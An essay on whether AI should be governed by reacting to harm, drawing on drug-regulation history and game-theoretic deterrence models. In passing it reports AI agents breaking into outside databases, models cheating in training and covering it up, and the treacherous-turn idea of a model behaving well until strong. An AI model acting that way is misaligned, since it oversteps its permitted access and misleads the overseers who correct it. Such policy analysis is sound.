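# Governing AI by responding to harm: the repeated-game argument and its limits

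## What it means to govern by responding to harm

Reactive governance of artificial intelligence (AI), which lawyers call *ex post*, means correcting companies, products or rules after an AI system has done harm and someone has noticed. Preventive, or *ex ante*, governance uses rules that apply before any harm has occurred, such as licences, required tests and bans. Governments use both for medicines, cars and aircraft, and much of the dispute over AI is about how to combine them. People who favour the reactive approach often argue that AI risk is a repeated game, in which the same parties act many times and can learn from earlier rounds. On this view, harms come in a series, the early ones are survivable, and society has another chance to respond after each one. Critics answer that one of those harms might leave society with no further chance to respond.

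Legislators face this choice in practice. U.S. state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on designing such laws (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026).

### Which tools belong where

Curl and Rozenshtein classify licensing, limits on what a system can do, and testing before release as mainly preventive. Incident reporting and duties to take down harmful content are mainly reactive. Product recalls and new rules that a government writes after an accident are also reactive. Lawsuits for injury don't fit neatly into either group, because a court awards compensation after the harm, but the prospect of paying it gives companies a reason to be careful beforehand.

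Whether a fine is reactive depends on the event that triggers it. A fine for injuring someone is reactive, but a fine for selling without a licence enforces a preventive rule, even though the company pays it after the violation. Many statutes combine the two approaches. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks in advance and to report critical safety incidents when they happen.

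The standard economic treatment of the choice between liability and regulation is Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). In it, the choice depends on whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed why neither tool gets the level of risk right by itself and why using both is generally better. Regulators lack perfect information, and liability gives too weak an incentive when a company might never be sued or might go bankrupt before paying.

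Kaminski (2023) found in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that AI law has nonetheless leaned towards prevention, mostly through risk assessments and similar duties. Kaminski objects that this kind of regulation usually does not compensate injured people and lacks the feedback that lawsuits provide. That feedback is an advantage of reacting to harm, but it depends on someone being injured first. Companies pay first for preventive rules and tend to pass the cost on to customers. Under a reactive regime, as Curl and Rozenshtein point out, victims bear the loss first and then have to seek payment through a slow and uncertain process.

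### The corrective loop

Six things must happen before a harm leads to a correction that works. Curl and Rozenshtein identify most of the AI obstacles listed here.

1. A harm occurs. Until then a purely reactive system has nothing to work on, and a dangerous product that has not yet hurt anyone stays on sale. The loop also ends here if the harm leaves nobody able to respond.
2. Someone notices it. The company often holds the evidence. When people suspect a platform of damaging its users' mental health, the platform is frequently the only party with the behavioural data, such as time spent on a device, that would help to settle the matter.
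3. Someone traces it to a cause. A teenager's distress can have many causes besides a chatbot. Even when an AI system has plainly given false medical information, the developer, the business that deployed it, the platform that carried it and the user who trusted it could each have prevented the injury.
4. A body with power decides to act. An agency needs legal authority, technical expertise and a budget. A court needs a defendant whom it can identify and reach, which excludes many foreign and anonymous offenders. Judges can also block a legislature's answer, as federal courts did with election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California on free-speech grounds.
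5. The correction takes effect. A company may treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. If new firms can enter the market cheaply, a rule that binds only the established ones may simply move the activity to less scrupulous providers.
6. Someone checks that it worked. It is fairly easy to verify that a shipment of chips crossed a border. It is much harder to verify that a company's internal safety practices match its public commitments, and that takes whistleblowers, audits or investigations.

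A corrective action is anything that makes the harm less likely to recur, such as a withdrawal, a repair, a penalty or a new rule. The response lag is the time from when the harm first appears to when a correction takes effect, so it includes everything from noticing the harm to the end of step five.

Each step depends on the one before it, so one weak step can make the whole process fail. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps after the harm succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others. The full loop then succeeds in 0.9⁵ of cases, or about 59%. If one step succeeds only one time in ten, perhaps because no agency has authority over the product, the figure falls below 7%, and it would be only 10% even if the other four steps never failed.

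### Elixir Sulfanilamide

American drug law provides a well-documented example of the loop. Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, for some time as a tablet and a powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported demand for a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze, and the company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, a history written for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), traces what followed almost day by day.

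The first of 633 shipments went out in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association (AMA) heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that an unfamiliar sulfanilamide compound had killed several patients. The AMA obtained samples, and its laboratory identified diethylene glycol as the poison. The AMA then issued warnings by newspaper and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October, from a doctor in New York. Private physicians did most of the work of noticing and tracing the harm, which took about six weeks from the first shipment.

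The fourth step nearly failed because selling a toxic drug was legal. The only charge the FDA could bring was misbranding, on the grounds that the word "elixir" implied the product had alcohol in it and it had none. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal authority to ensure the drug's recovery.

The company had already sent telegrams to more than 1,000 salesmen, druggists and doctors asking for the product back, but without indicating that it was lethal. The FDA insisted that the company send a second, blunter set, and assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They recovered 234 gallons and 1 pint of the 240 gallons that the company had made and distributed. Patients had drunk the rest, a little under six gallons.

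Checking what sellers and doctors reported mattered as much as the recall itself. A Georgia druggist told an inspector that only 6 ounces were missing from a returned gallon and that the one patient who took them was well. A second inspector, at the company's headquarters, measured the gallon and found 12 ounces missing. Two more customers had bought the elixir, and both were dead. A South Carolina doctor reported five patients and no deaths, but four had died. The agency would have missed those deaths, and perhaps some of the bottles, if it had relied on what sellers and prescribers told it.

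The elixir killed 105 people, according to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995). The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* gives the same total, made up of 71 adults and 34 children. A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had stalled in Congress. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed in June 1938, about eight months after the Tulsa reports. The act responded to one harm with a preventive rule for every later drug, requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to Wax, the agency had mainly confiscated bad products before the act and was increasingly occupied with evaluating new ones after it.

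Harm does not always lead to regulation. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars of regulation now widely accept that new regulatory laws follow tragedies. But a list of such laws omits the tragedies that no law followed. Walter Campbell, the FDA's commissioner in 1937, named several. One was dinitrophenol, a drug that had reached the market some years earlier and was still killing and blinding people when he spoke. People had noticed the harm and knew its cause, but no law had followed.

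### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The best-known test of the new rule began in September 1960, when the FDA received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. Under the 1938 act, an application took effect automatically unless the agency acted within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had joined the FDA weeks earlier, judged the evidence closer to testimonial than to science and returned the application as incomplete. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves, and she asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, but they supported her refusal, according to FDA historian John Swann in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*.

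Elsewhere the response to harm was slow. Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations between 1957 and 1962, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). (Swann's estimate is 8,000 to 10,000.) Reports of birth defects appeared early, but people either failed to connect them with the drug or denied the connection. Two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently confirmed the cause only in 1961, and withdrawals began that November. The response was slower than in 1937 partly for biological reasons. The elixir made the patient who drank it ill, often while the bottle was still in the house, whereas thalidomide harmed the embryo between about 20 and 36 days after conception, and the child's injuries became visible months later.

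The United States had about 17 cases. About seven involved pills that parents had brought from abroad. The other ten or so resulted from experimental use, which the 1938 act left loosely supervised. The manufacturer had given the unapproved drug to more than 1,000 doctors in the name of research, and they gave it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women.

Congress closed that gap with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun by investigating drug prices in 1959, and his bill was struggling until he and his staff leaked the Kelsey story to the *Washington Post*, which ran it in July 1962. The law's most famous provision required companies to prove that a drug works. That would have done little against thalidomide, which by Vargesson's account was a very effective sedative. The new controls on clinical trials were far more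 relevant. A disaster can win votes for a bill drafted to address a different problem, so the correction may not match the harm.

An FDA history rightly describes the 1962 law as part of a "trend toward preventive lawmaking", but the law also required companies to report adverse reactions to the agency. This strengthened reactive governance by making later harms easier to notice. In drug regulation, preventive and reactive governance have been stages of one process. A harm leads to a rule, the rule prevents some later harms, and the harms it doesn't prevent show what it left out.

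The process also never quite finishes. Doctors in Brazil still use thalidomide to treat complications of leprosy. Some patients have shared their pills with people who did not know the danger, and Vargesson reports a new generation of children with the same injuries.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Drug regulators could act late because they could still take a drug off the shelf. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, doubted that acting late would work for technology in general. He argued that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). This happens through what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which firms invest in the technology,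 other systems come to depend on it, and the people who profit from it resist change.

Since nobody can foresee every error, Collingridge advised favouring technologies whose errors people can find quickly and fix cheaply. The "control cost" of a decision is the cost of applying the remedy if the decision proves mistaken. Long lead times, very large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure all raise that cost, and keeping alternatives available lowers it. Elixir Sulfanilamide was an easy case by this standard because it came in bottles, the company had shipping records, and patients could go back to tablets.

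*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that looks back over some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, finds that the dilemma's tension between knowledge and control is real but far from absolute. A new technology often does harm in a known way, so regulators can recognise the danger early. The elixir, for example, was a new product, but medical journals had already reported that its solvent was toxic. Trouble and delay are more likely when the mechanism of harm is new, as with ozone-depleting chemicals. The article also lists AI among the technologies so loosely defined that both knowledge and control tend to be weak.

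Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Acting early on AI can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) argue that lawmakers have more than one chance to regulate, since they can revise a rule once they know more. They concede that lawmakers seldom do, because agreement is hard to win, institutions prefer stability, and rules become entrenched.

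In many of the successes that *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes, regulation started late and caught up. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. By the article's standard, this pattern is a success only if the systems absorbing the damage do not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime. Air quality mostly met that condition, and so did the American drug market, although the harm there included 105 deaths in 1937. It is much less clear whether AI meets it, and the case for governing AI by responding to harm depends on the answer.

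## The argument that AI risk is a repeated game

Defenders of reactive governance think AI meets that condition. They expect its harms to resemble those of unsafe drugs and polluting cars, which people corrected one after another while the rest of society carried on. Their argument needs six premises, which they seldom state in full.

1. AI harms come in a series. There are many of them, and they grow in steps, with no single harm dwarfing everything before it. If this is false, the first serious harm may also be the worst, and nobody will have had any practice.
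2. The early ones are survivable, in the sense that they leave courts, companies and governments able to act. If they aren't, the series ends before anyone can correct anything.
3. They are detectable, so that someone can notice them and trace them to an AI system. They are also legible, so that their cause and seriousness are clear to people with the power to act. Otherwise harm builds up with no response, or people fix the wrong thing.
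4. Someone with power corrects them. If nobody does, society knows about the harm and puts up with it, as Americans did with dinitrophenol in the 1930s.
5. The correction arrives before the next, larger harm. If it comes later than that, it may apply to a system that developers have already replaced.
6. Its lessons carry over to stronger systems. If they don't, people become good at preventing the last accident, and their success gives them false confidence about the next one.

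If all six hold, society gets repeated chances to respond, and it doesn't have to foresee every danger in advance.

Repetition makes some of these premises more likely to hold, because a society can miss several chances to respond, and makes one less likely to hold, because the society has to survive every harm. Suppose a government acts on only one harm in three, at random. Over ten harms, it has a 98% chance of acting at least once. But suppose also that each harm has a 3% chance of being irrecoverable, meaning that no further correction is possible afterwards. The chance of getting through all ten is then only 74%, and it falls with every further round.

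### Learning and deterrence

Game theorists reserve the term "repeated game" for situations in which players face the same choice over and over and respond to one another. People who would cheat a stranger once will often cooperate with someone they expect to meet again, because cheating now would hurt them later. When people apply the term to AI, they tend to conflate the claim that society learns from each round with the claim that developers behave better because they expect later rounds in which courts, regulators and customers can punish them.

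Learning usually requires a harm or at least a near miss, whereas deterrence is most successful when no harm occurs. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour, and automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. Regulators learned from the crash and introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. These would have worked even if no trading firm had feared a penalty. The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster was closer to a failure of deterrence, because the knowledge that would have prevented it was already in print but the company had too little reason to look for it.

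The two claims also depend on different premises. Learning fails if lessons don't carry over to stronger systems. Deterrence can still work in that case, since a company that fears punishment has a reason to guard against unfamiliar harms as well as familiar ones. But deterrence fails if the company expects that nobody will trace the harm to it, that nobody will act, or that it won't be around for the later rounds.

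Only deterrence is a repeated game in the strict sense, because its players respond to one another, while learning from accidents is trial and error. Even deterrence matches the model only loosely, since AI systems grow more capable between rounds and the players never face quite the same choice twice.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The classic argument for learning from error is much older than the AI debate. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defended it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the editor of *American Scientist* written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He opposed the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against error. Proving that no harm will occur is extremely expensive, he argued, because someone has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. First models are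 rarely reliable, and they become safer because people use them and fix the faults. Resources spent on dangers that never arrive are also unavailable for those that do.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, and resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his 1988 book *Searching for Safety*, sets strict conditions for preferring anticipation. People must know what will go wrong, when, how to prevent it and how much prevention is enough, and they must act on that knowledge. A review essay by Short (1990), *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, reports that Wildavsky preferred resilience even when people could predict a change but did not know what to do about it, or knew what to do but could not predict the change.

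Almost nobody claims to know what AI will do and when, so by this test society should mostly react. But the test covers only how much people know, not how bad an error could be. Elsewhere, Wildavsky described trial and error as a way of courting small dangers to avoid or lessen big ones, which presupposes that the trials are small. In the 1979 letter, he conceded that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond, and he allowed for anticipating the most likely or most dangerous evils. Wildavsky and Sanford Weiner had gone further in an earlier article, *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), writing that if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe, "we would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover".

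So the best-known advocate of trial and error treated survivability as a condition that has to be checked. He and Weiner also saw that checking it is hard, because only a limited number of harms have appeared but potentially limitless others might, and a society could exhaust itself guarding against all of them.

Wildavsky's version also relied on variety. He wanted many sources of energy, so that if one failed the others would keep running, and he wrote that he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. This fits AI less well, because many products run on a handful of underlying models. A fault in one model can reach all the products that use it at once, so releasing it is no longer a small trial.

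Short accepts that some initial risks are necessary for long-term safety but thinks Wildavsky overstates the point. Many "new" hazards had existed all along, and scientists discovered them through careful monitoring. Somebody had to pay for that monitoring before the harm was known, and much of it might not have existed if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky preferred. Short also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and says little about who bears them. People who may suffer from someone else's errors are unlikely to be much comforted by the promise that everyone will be safer later.

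### Barnett on public attention and the "last try"

Wildavsky wrote about whether society should respond to harm instead of anticipating it. Whether it actually will respond to AI is a separate matter, and one of the more confident answers comes from Matthew Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of short posts. Barnett, who co-founded an AI start-up, thinks societies usually regulate new technologies too heavily and says he has difficulty naming one that is clearly under-regulated. (A commenter promptly offered synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous.)

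He had made the case at greater length in 2023, against stories in which the public and its leaders fail to react to the danger. As evidence, he cited that year's executive order on AI from President Biden, British summit on AI safety, congressional hearing, and statement by prominent scientists warning of extinction. He estimated a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models.

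Barnett stressed that all this happened while AI was still relatively harmless. If so, the response supports the repeated-game argument less than it first seems to. Governments that acted because new chatbots alarmed them were anticipating harm, so their actions are little evidence of how well they correct harm that has already happened. The response was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

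In 2023 Barnett also argued that the claim that humanity gets only one try at building advanced AI safely conflates two ideas. The first is that the first general AI system will kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He rejected this because the first general systems already exist and are far too weak to do it, and because capabilities have grown quickly but incrementally. The second is that nobody can reverse the wide adoption of AI, which he accepted as plausible but thought equally true of electricity and the internet. A system able to overpower everyone else would come after many others, so he called it a "last try" rather than a first.

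This is a good answer to anyone who thinks there will be no practice before the attempt on which failure would be irrecoverable. It is a weaker answer to someone who accepts that there will be practice but doubts that it will resemble that attempt. That attempt still has to succeed, however many came before it, so the argument depends mainly on premise 6.

Barnett does argue for that premise. Judging work is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to supervise a model slightly smarter than themselves and train it to behave well. They can then use that model to help supervise a smarter one, and so on. Another commenter replied that researchers had tried something similar, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones in a chain. The commenter said the chain helped on chess puzzles but not on the task closest to training a chatbot. One set of experiments on old models doesn't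 settle the matter, but it does mean that nobody should assume that each step in the chain will work.

Another threat to premise 6 is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong. If this happened, people would draw the wrong lesson from every early round. Barnett argues that today's language models plainly aren't doing this, and that their good behaviour therefore counts as real evidence. That seems fair for the models he had in mind, but it is less reassuring about later systems that might be better at recognising when people are testing them.

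### Narayanan and Kapoor on resilience

The most developed modern version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They define resilience as acting before a harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They want early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in place beforehand, but they oppose most attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI.

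They expect a series of survivable harms because of how organisations adopt technology. A system has to work reliably somewhere less important before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars are a real example. Developers spent more than two decades letting them into gradually harder conditions, because safety limited how far each step could go beyond the last.

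The argument is weakest when a system behaves well in an unimportant job but badly in an important one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models. They regard it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

They acknowledge that industries differ in legibility. When a self-driving car hits someone, people can usually tell what failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. When a social media feed seems to harm its users, researchers are still arguing about the cause years later, and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others feeds.

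Narayanan and Kapoor also offer evidence for deterrence. Cruise, a self-driving company that expanded aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They believe that poor safety caused these failures, and that the constant threat of losing a licence kept the other companies careful. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on four companies, and the fate of one of them, Tesla, was undecided when they wrote. Deterrence here also depended on licensing, a preventive rule that gave regulators something to take away.

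Their answer to whether lessons carry over is more original. They would put most defences outside the AI model, such as in email filters, browsers and the companies that synthesise DNA to order. A filter can catch a fraudulent email whichever model wrote it, so people don't have to relearn the defence each time a stronger model appears. This works as long as the stronger model's attacks come through the same channels and the defence can still stop them.

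A year later, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan qualified the argument in two ways. They point out that attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They also call the government's record on resilience "underwhelming", since even measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency and auditing, had produced no concrete federal action. They still prefer better ordinary policymaking to emergency powers, but on their own account premise 4 largely did not hold in the United States in early 2026.

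The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects their overall view. It disputes six of their theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it sufficiently without first making its goals safe.

### Three essays from 2026

Three shorter pieces from 2026 defend parts of the argument after a year of more alarming incidents. In the best-known incident, called the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into outside databases.

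Hanania (2026) argues in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* that new technologies usually reveal their risks quickly. Railways, cars and aeroplanes killed people as soon as they came into use. Hanania excludes medical discoveries such as thalidomide, but other counterexamples remain. Companies sold ozone-depleting refrigerants from the 1930s, but chemists did not identify the danger until 1974. Cars killed pedestrians at once, but the damage that leaded petrol did to children's brains took decades to establish. The first harm to appear shows that a technology is dangerous, but it may reveal very little about the worst harm the technology can do.

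Hanania also compares the recent AI incidents to crash tests on cars without seat belts or airbags. An essay in the Breakthrough Journal instead compares them to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails. According to the essay, every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deliberately switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. Such testing lets developers learn what they would otherwise learn from an accident, which strengthens the claim that early harms are survivable. But unlike crash-test dummies, these agents got out of the laboratory and into other people's systems.

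The same essay reports a detail that counts against legibility. During training, the models had sometimes cheated without anyone noticing, and the training process had rewarded them for it, which made both cheating and covering it up more likely later. These were earlier rounds of the game, and each undetected failure had made the problem worse. The Breakthrough Journal essay describes the tactics as somewhat reassuring because human hackers had used such methods for decades. That is a reasonable argument that existing security practice will carry over, but it applies less well to methods that no human has used.

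In his essay *2023*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball (2026) says he thinks people will shape how AI spreads, as they did with earlier general-purpose technologies, though AI may well matter more than most of those. He disputes the view, which he attributes to many people who fear catastrophe, that one AI model will change the world as soon as it exists, before anyone can influence the outcome. If he is right, there will be time for some response, but it may be short. A change that takes six months isn't immediate, but it can still happen before a legislature acts.

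Sorted by premise, the main lines of argument look like this.

| Premise | Who argues for it | Whose argument relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Harms come in a series | Barnett, Narayanan and Kapoor, Hanania, Ball | Wildavsky, Breakthrough Journal |
| 2. Early harms are survivable | Barnett, Narayanan and Kapoor, Breakthrough Journal | Wildavsky (as a condition), Hanania, Ball |
| 3. They are detectable and legible | Hanania; Narayanan and Kapoor for transport | Wildavsky, Barnett, Ball, Breakthrough Journal |
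| 4. Someone with power corrects them | Barnett; Narayanan and Kapoor for some industries | Wildavsky, Hanania, Ball, Breakthrough Journal |
| 5. The correction arrives in time | Narayanan and Kapoor; Ball in part | Wildavsky, Barnett, Hanania, Breakthrough Journal |
| 6. Lessons carry over | Wildavsky, Barnett, Breakthrough Journal; Narayanan and Kapoor for defences outside the model | Hanania, Ball |

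Premise 5 has the thinnest support, and most of that support comes from the expectation that organisations will adopt AI slowly.

### Have AI harms come in a graded series?

A series of harms is graded if the harms grow in steps small enough that coping with one is useful practice for the next. AI has already caused many small and medium-sized harms. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a sepsis prediction tool, sold to hospitals by the software company Epic, that missed two-thirds of cases. They also mention a New York City chatbot that told businesses to break the law, and an early Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations because Microsoft had not expected anyone to talk to it for so long. The Hugging Face break-in was more serious, and people recovered from that as well.

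These harms form a series, but they didn't get steadily worse over time. The Flash Crash happened more than a decade before Bing's chatbot, involved much simpler software and did far more damage. The damage depended more on what people had connected the software to than on how capable it was. This fits the view that risk depends mainly on where people use AI. It also means that many harms stayed small because people kept unproven systems away from critical jobs, and that harms will keep coming in a range of sizes only while people continue to do so.

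The record of AI harms is poor. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public collection, draws on news reports, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn that it inherits the press's biases about what counts as news. Journalists may report a chatbot's bizarre remark but never cover a slightly unfair hiring tool. A rising count could mean more harm or just more journalists covering AI. No such record could include a harm that left nobody able to keep records, so the absence of one is little evidence against the risk.

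Even a perfect record would not settle what happens next. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this implies a normal future. A simple calculation supports this. If the sizes of harms follow a power law, as the sizes of earthquakes and wars roughly do, the chance that the next record-breaking harm is at least ten times worse than the previous record is 10^−α, where α measures how quickly large harms become rare. That chance is 1% if α is 2 and about 32% if α is 0.5. Telling these values apart requires data on many large harms, and data on many small ones may not help much.

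Steady progress in capability can also produce a sudden jump in harm. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attack depends on many steps besides information, such as getting materials and equipment and having practical skill. If an attack has ten independent steps that must all succeed, and AI help gives the attacker a 50% chance at each, the attack works about once in a thousand attempts. At 70% it works about 3% of the time, and at 90% about 35%. Someone watching only the outcomes would see nearly every attempt fail for most of the rise from 50% to 90%.

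The same arithmetic supports the case for resilience. If screening cuts the attacker's chance at just one of the ten steps from 90% to 10%, the overall chance falls from 35% to about 4%. But the screening has to be in place before the first attack succeeds, and a long run of failed attacks would give governments little reason to pay for it.

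## How the prospect of punishment changes what developers do

The threat of punishment is more likely to deter a developer from cutting corners when the developer would gain little by it, would probably be caught, and cares about the future profits it would lose. For AI, how much developers care about future profits may matter most.

### Why repetition makes restraint possible

In game theory, a game has players, choices, and payoffs that depend on what everyone chooses. Suppose two AI developers each choose between careful and careless work. If both are careful, each earns 3. If both are careless, each earns 1, because accidents reduce their profits. If only one is careless, it reaches the market first and earns 5, while the other earns nothing. In a single round, each developer earns more by being careless, whatever its rival does, so both are careless and each earns 1. This is a version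 of the prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose they play every year, with no fixed end. Each is careful until the other is careless, then careless forever after. A player that breaks this rule gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor, d, the weight a player puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's. If d is 0.9, a dollar next year counts for 90 cents today. A low d can reflect impatience or doubt that the game will continue. The discounted later losses add up to 2d/(1−d), so they outweigh the immediate gain whenever d is above 0.5.

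The general result, known as the folk theorem, is that if players are patient enough and can see what the others did, the threat of retaliation can sustain almost any pattern of play that leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. Permanent carelessness can sustain itself too, so repetition makes good behaviour possible but doesn't guarantee it. The result for the two developers also needs an open-ended game. If both know which round is the last, neither has a reason to be careful in it. That removes the reason to be careful in the round before, and so on back to the start.

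### A small model of deterrence

Courts, regulators and customers can do the punishing instead of rivals. Suppose a careful developer earns a profit of P each round. Over all rounds, that is worth P + dP + d²P and so on, which adds up to P/(1−d). A careless developer earns P+G, where G is the gain from cutting corners. In each round there is a chance q that someone catches it, and after that it earns nothing. It reaches the next round with chance 1−q, so its expected total is (P+G)/(1−d(1−q)). Care pays at least as well as carelessness when

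G/P ≤ dq/(1−d).

If d is 0.9 and q, the chance of getting caught, is 0.2, the limit is 1.8. The threat of losing future business is then enough to deter carelessness that would raise profit to as much as 180% above normal. If d is 0.5 and q is unchanged, the limit is only 0.2, or 20%.

When d is high, a small change in it has a large effect on the limit. Halving q from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the limit from 180% to 90%, but lowering d from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts it from 180% to 80%.

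A developer that expects, rightly or wrongly, a decisive lead or an end to normal competition acts as if d were low. Suppose a company would normally use a d of 0.9 but believes there is a 40% chance each year that somebody will build a system that ends the current market. Its effective d is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, and the limit falls to about 23%. The same belief probably also raises G, because being the first to build such a system is worth more.

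Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, argued for a similar conclusion in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They write that very rapid AI progress, even if smooth, might make development more like a one-shot game. Courts and regulators could also be too slow to keep up, and then q would fall along with d.

### Detection, penalties and rivals

The repeated-game model assumes that others can observe what developers do, but developers can partly choose how visible they are. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two ways to release an AI model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can log what users do with it. If the company lets anyone download the model, the victims of a later cyberattack may never be able to show that the attacker used it. A developer can therefore be less likely to lose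 a lawsuit if it chooses the riskier kind of release.

Rivals who want to hold one another to a safety agreement also need to see one another's conduct. If they never find out what the others did, they can't respond to it, and repeating the game gives them no more reason to cooperate than playing it once. Askell and colleagues add that companies may disagree in good faith about whether someone has broken an agreement, and that a little forgiveness can keep a misunderstanding from leading to growing distrust.

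The model's penalty is the loss of all future profit, which is much harsher than most real penalties. If getting caught costs only a share f of later profits, the limit shrinks to dqf/(1−d). With d at 0.9, q at 0.2 and f at 0.1, the limit is 18% instead of 180%. Fines can be weaker still. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's SB 53 limits financial penalties to $1 million. A one-in-five chance of paying $1 million deters only gains below $200,000, which is very little to a company with billions in revenue. Bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. Ramakrishnan cites research on other industries finding that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose in court.

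One company's restraint can also benefit another. Suppose a company earns 100 a year by being careful and could earn 200 by being careless. The gain is 100%, which is below the 180% limit, so the penalty is enough to deter it. Then rivals start cutting corners and taking its customers, so it now earns only 60 by being careful but could still earn 180 by being careless. The gain is now 120, or 200% of what it earns by being careful, and deterrence fails even though the penalty and the chance of getting caught haven't changed.

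A column in the Financial Express gives an example of the same problem. If OpenAI spent another six months testing a model while Anthropic and Google carried on, it could lose its lead, whereas a rule that bound all of them would remove the disadvantage. But if customers leave a careless company for a careful one, each punishment makes care more profitable, which may be part of what happened when Cruise lost its licence and Waymo kept operating.

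### What theory and one experiment say about AI races

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety: each company trusts the others to do their part, everyone gains a lot from joint caution, a company loses little by being the only cautious one, a company gains little by exploiting others' caution, and everyone loses a lot if nobody is cautious. Cooperation is harder when companies are close competitors, because a small cut in safety spending might be enough to overtake a rival.

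Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from speed, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and the market have together raised minimum safety standards. Industry self-regulation seems to need similar support. The American nuclear industry's own inspection body has a better reputation than the chemical industry's voluntary programme, possibly because a federal regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions. The argument is theoretical, supported by examples from other industries, and Askell and colleagues accept that being first in AI may be worth less than people assume.

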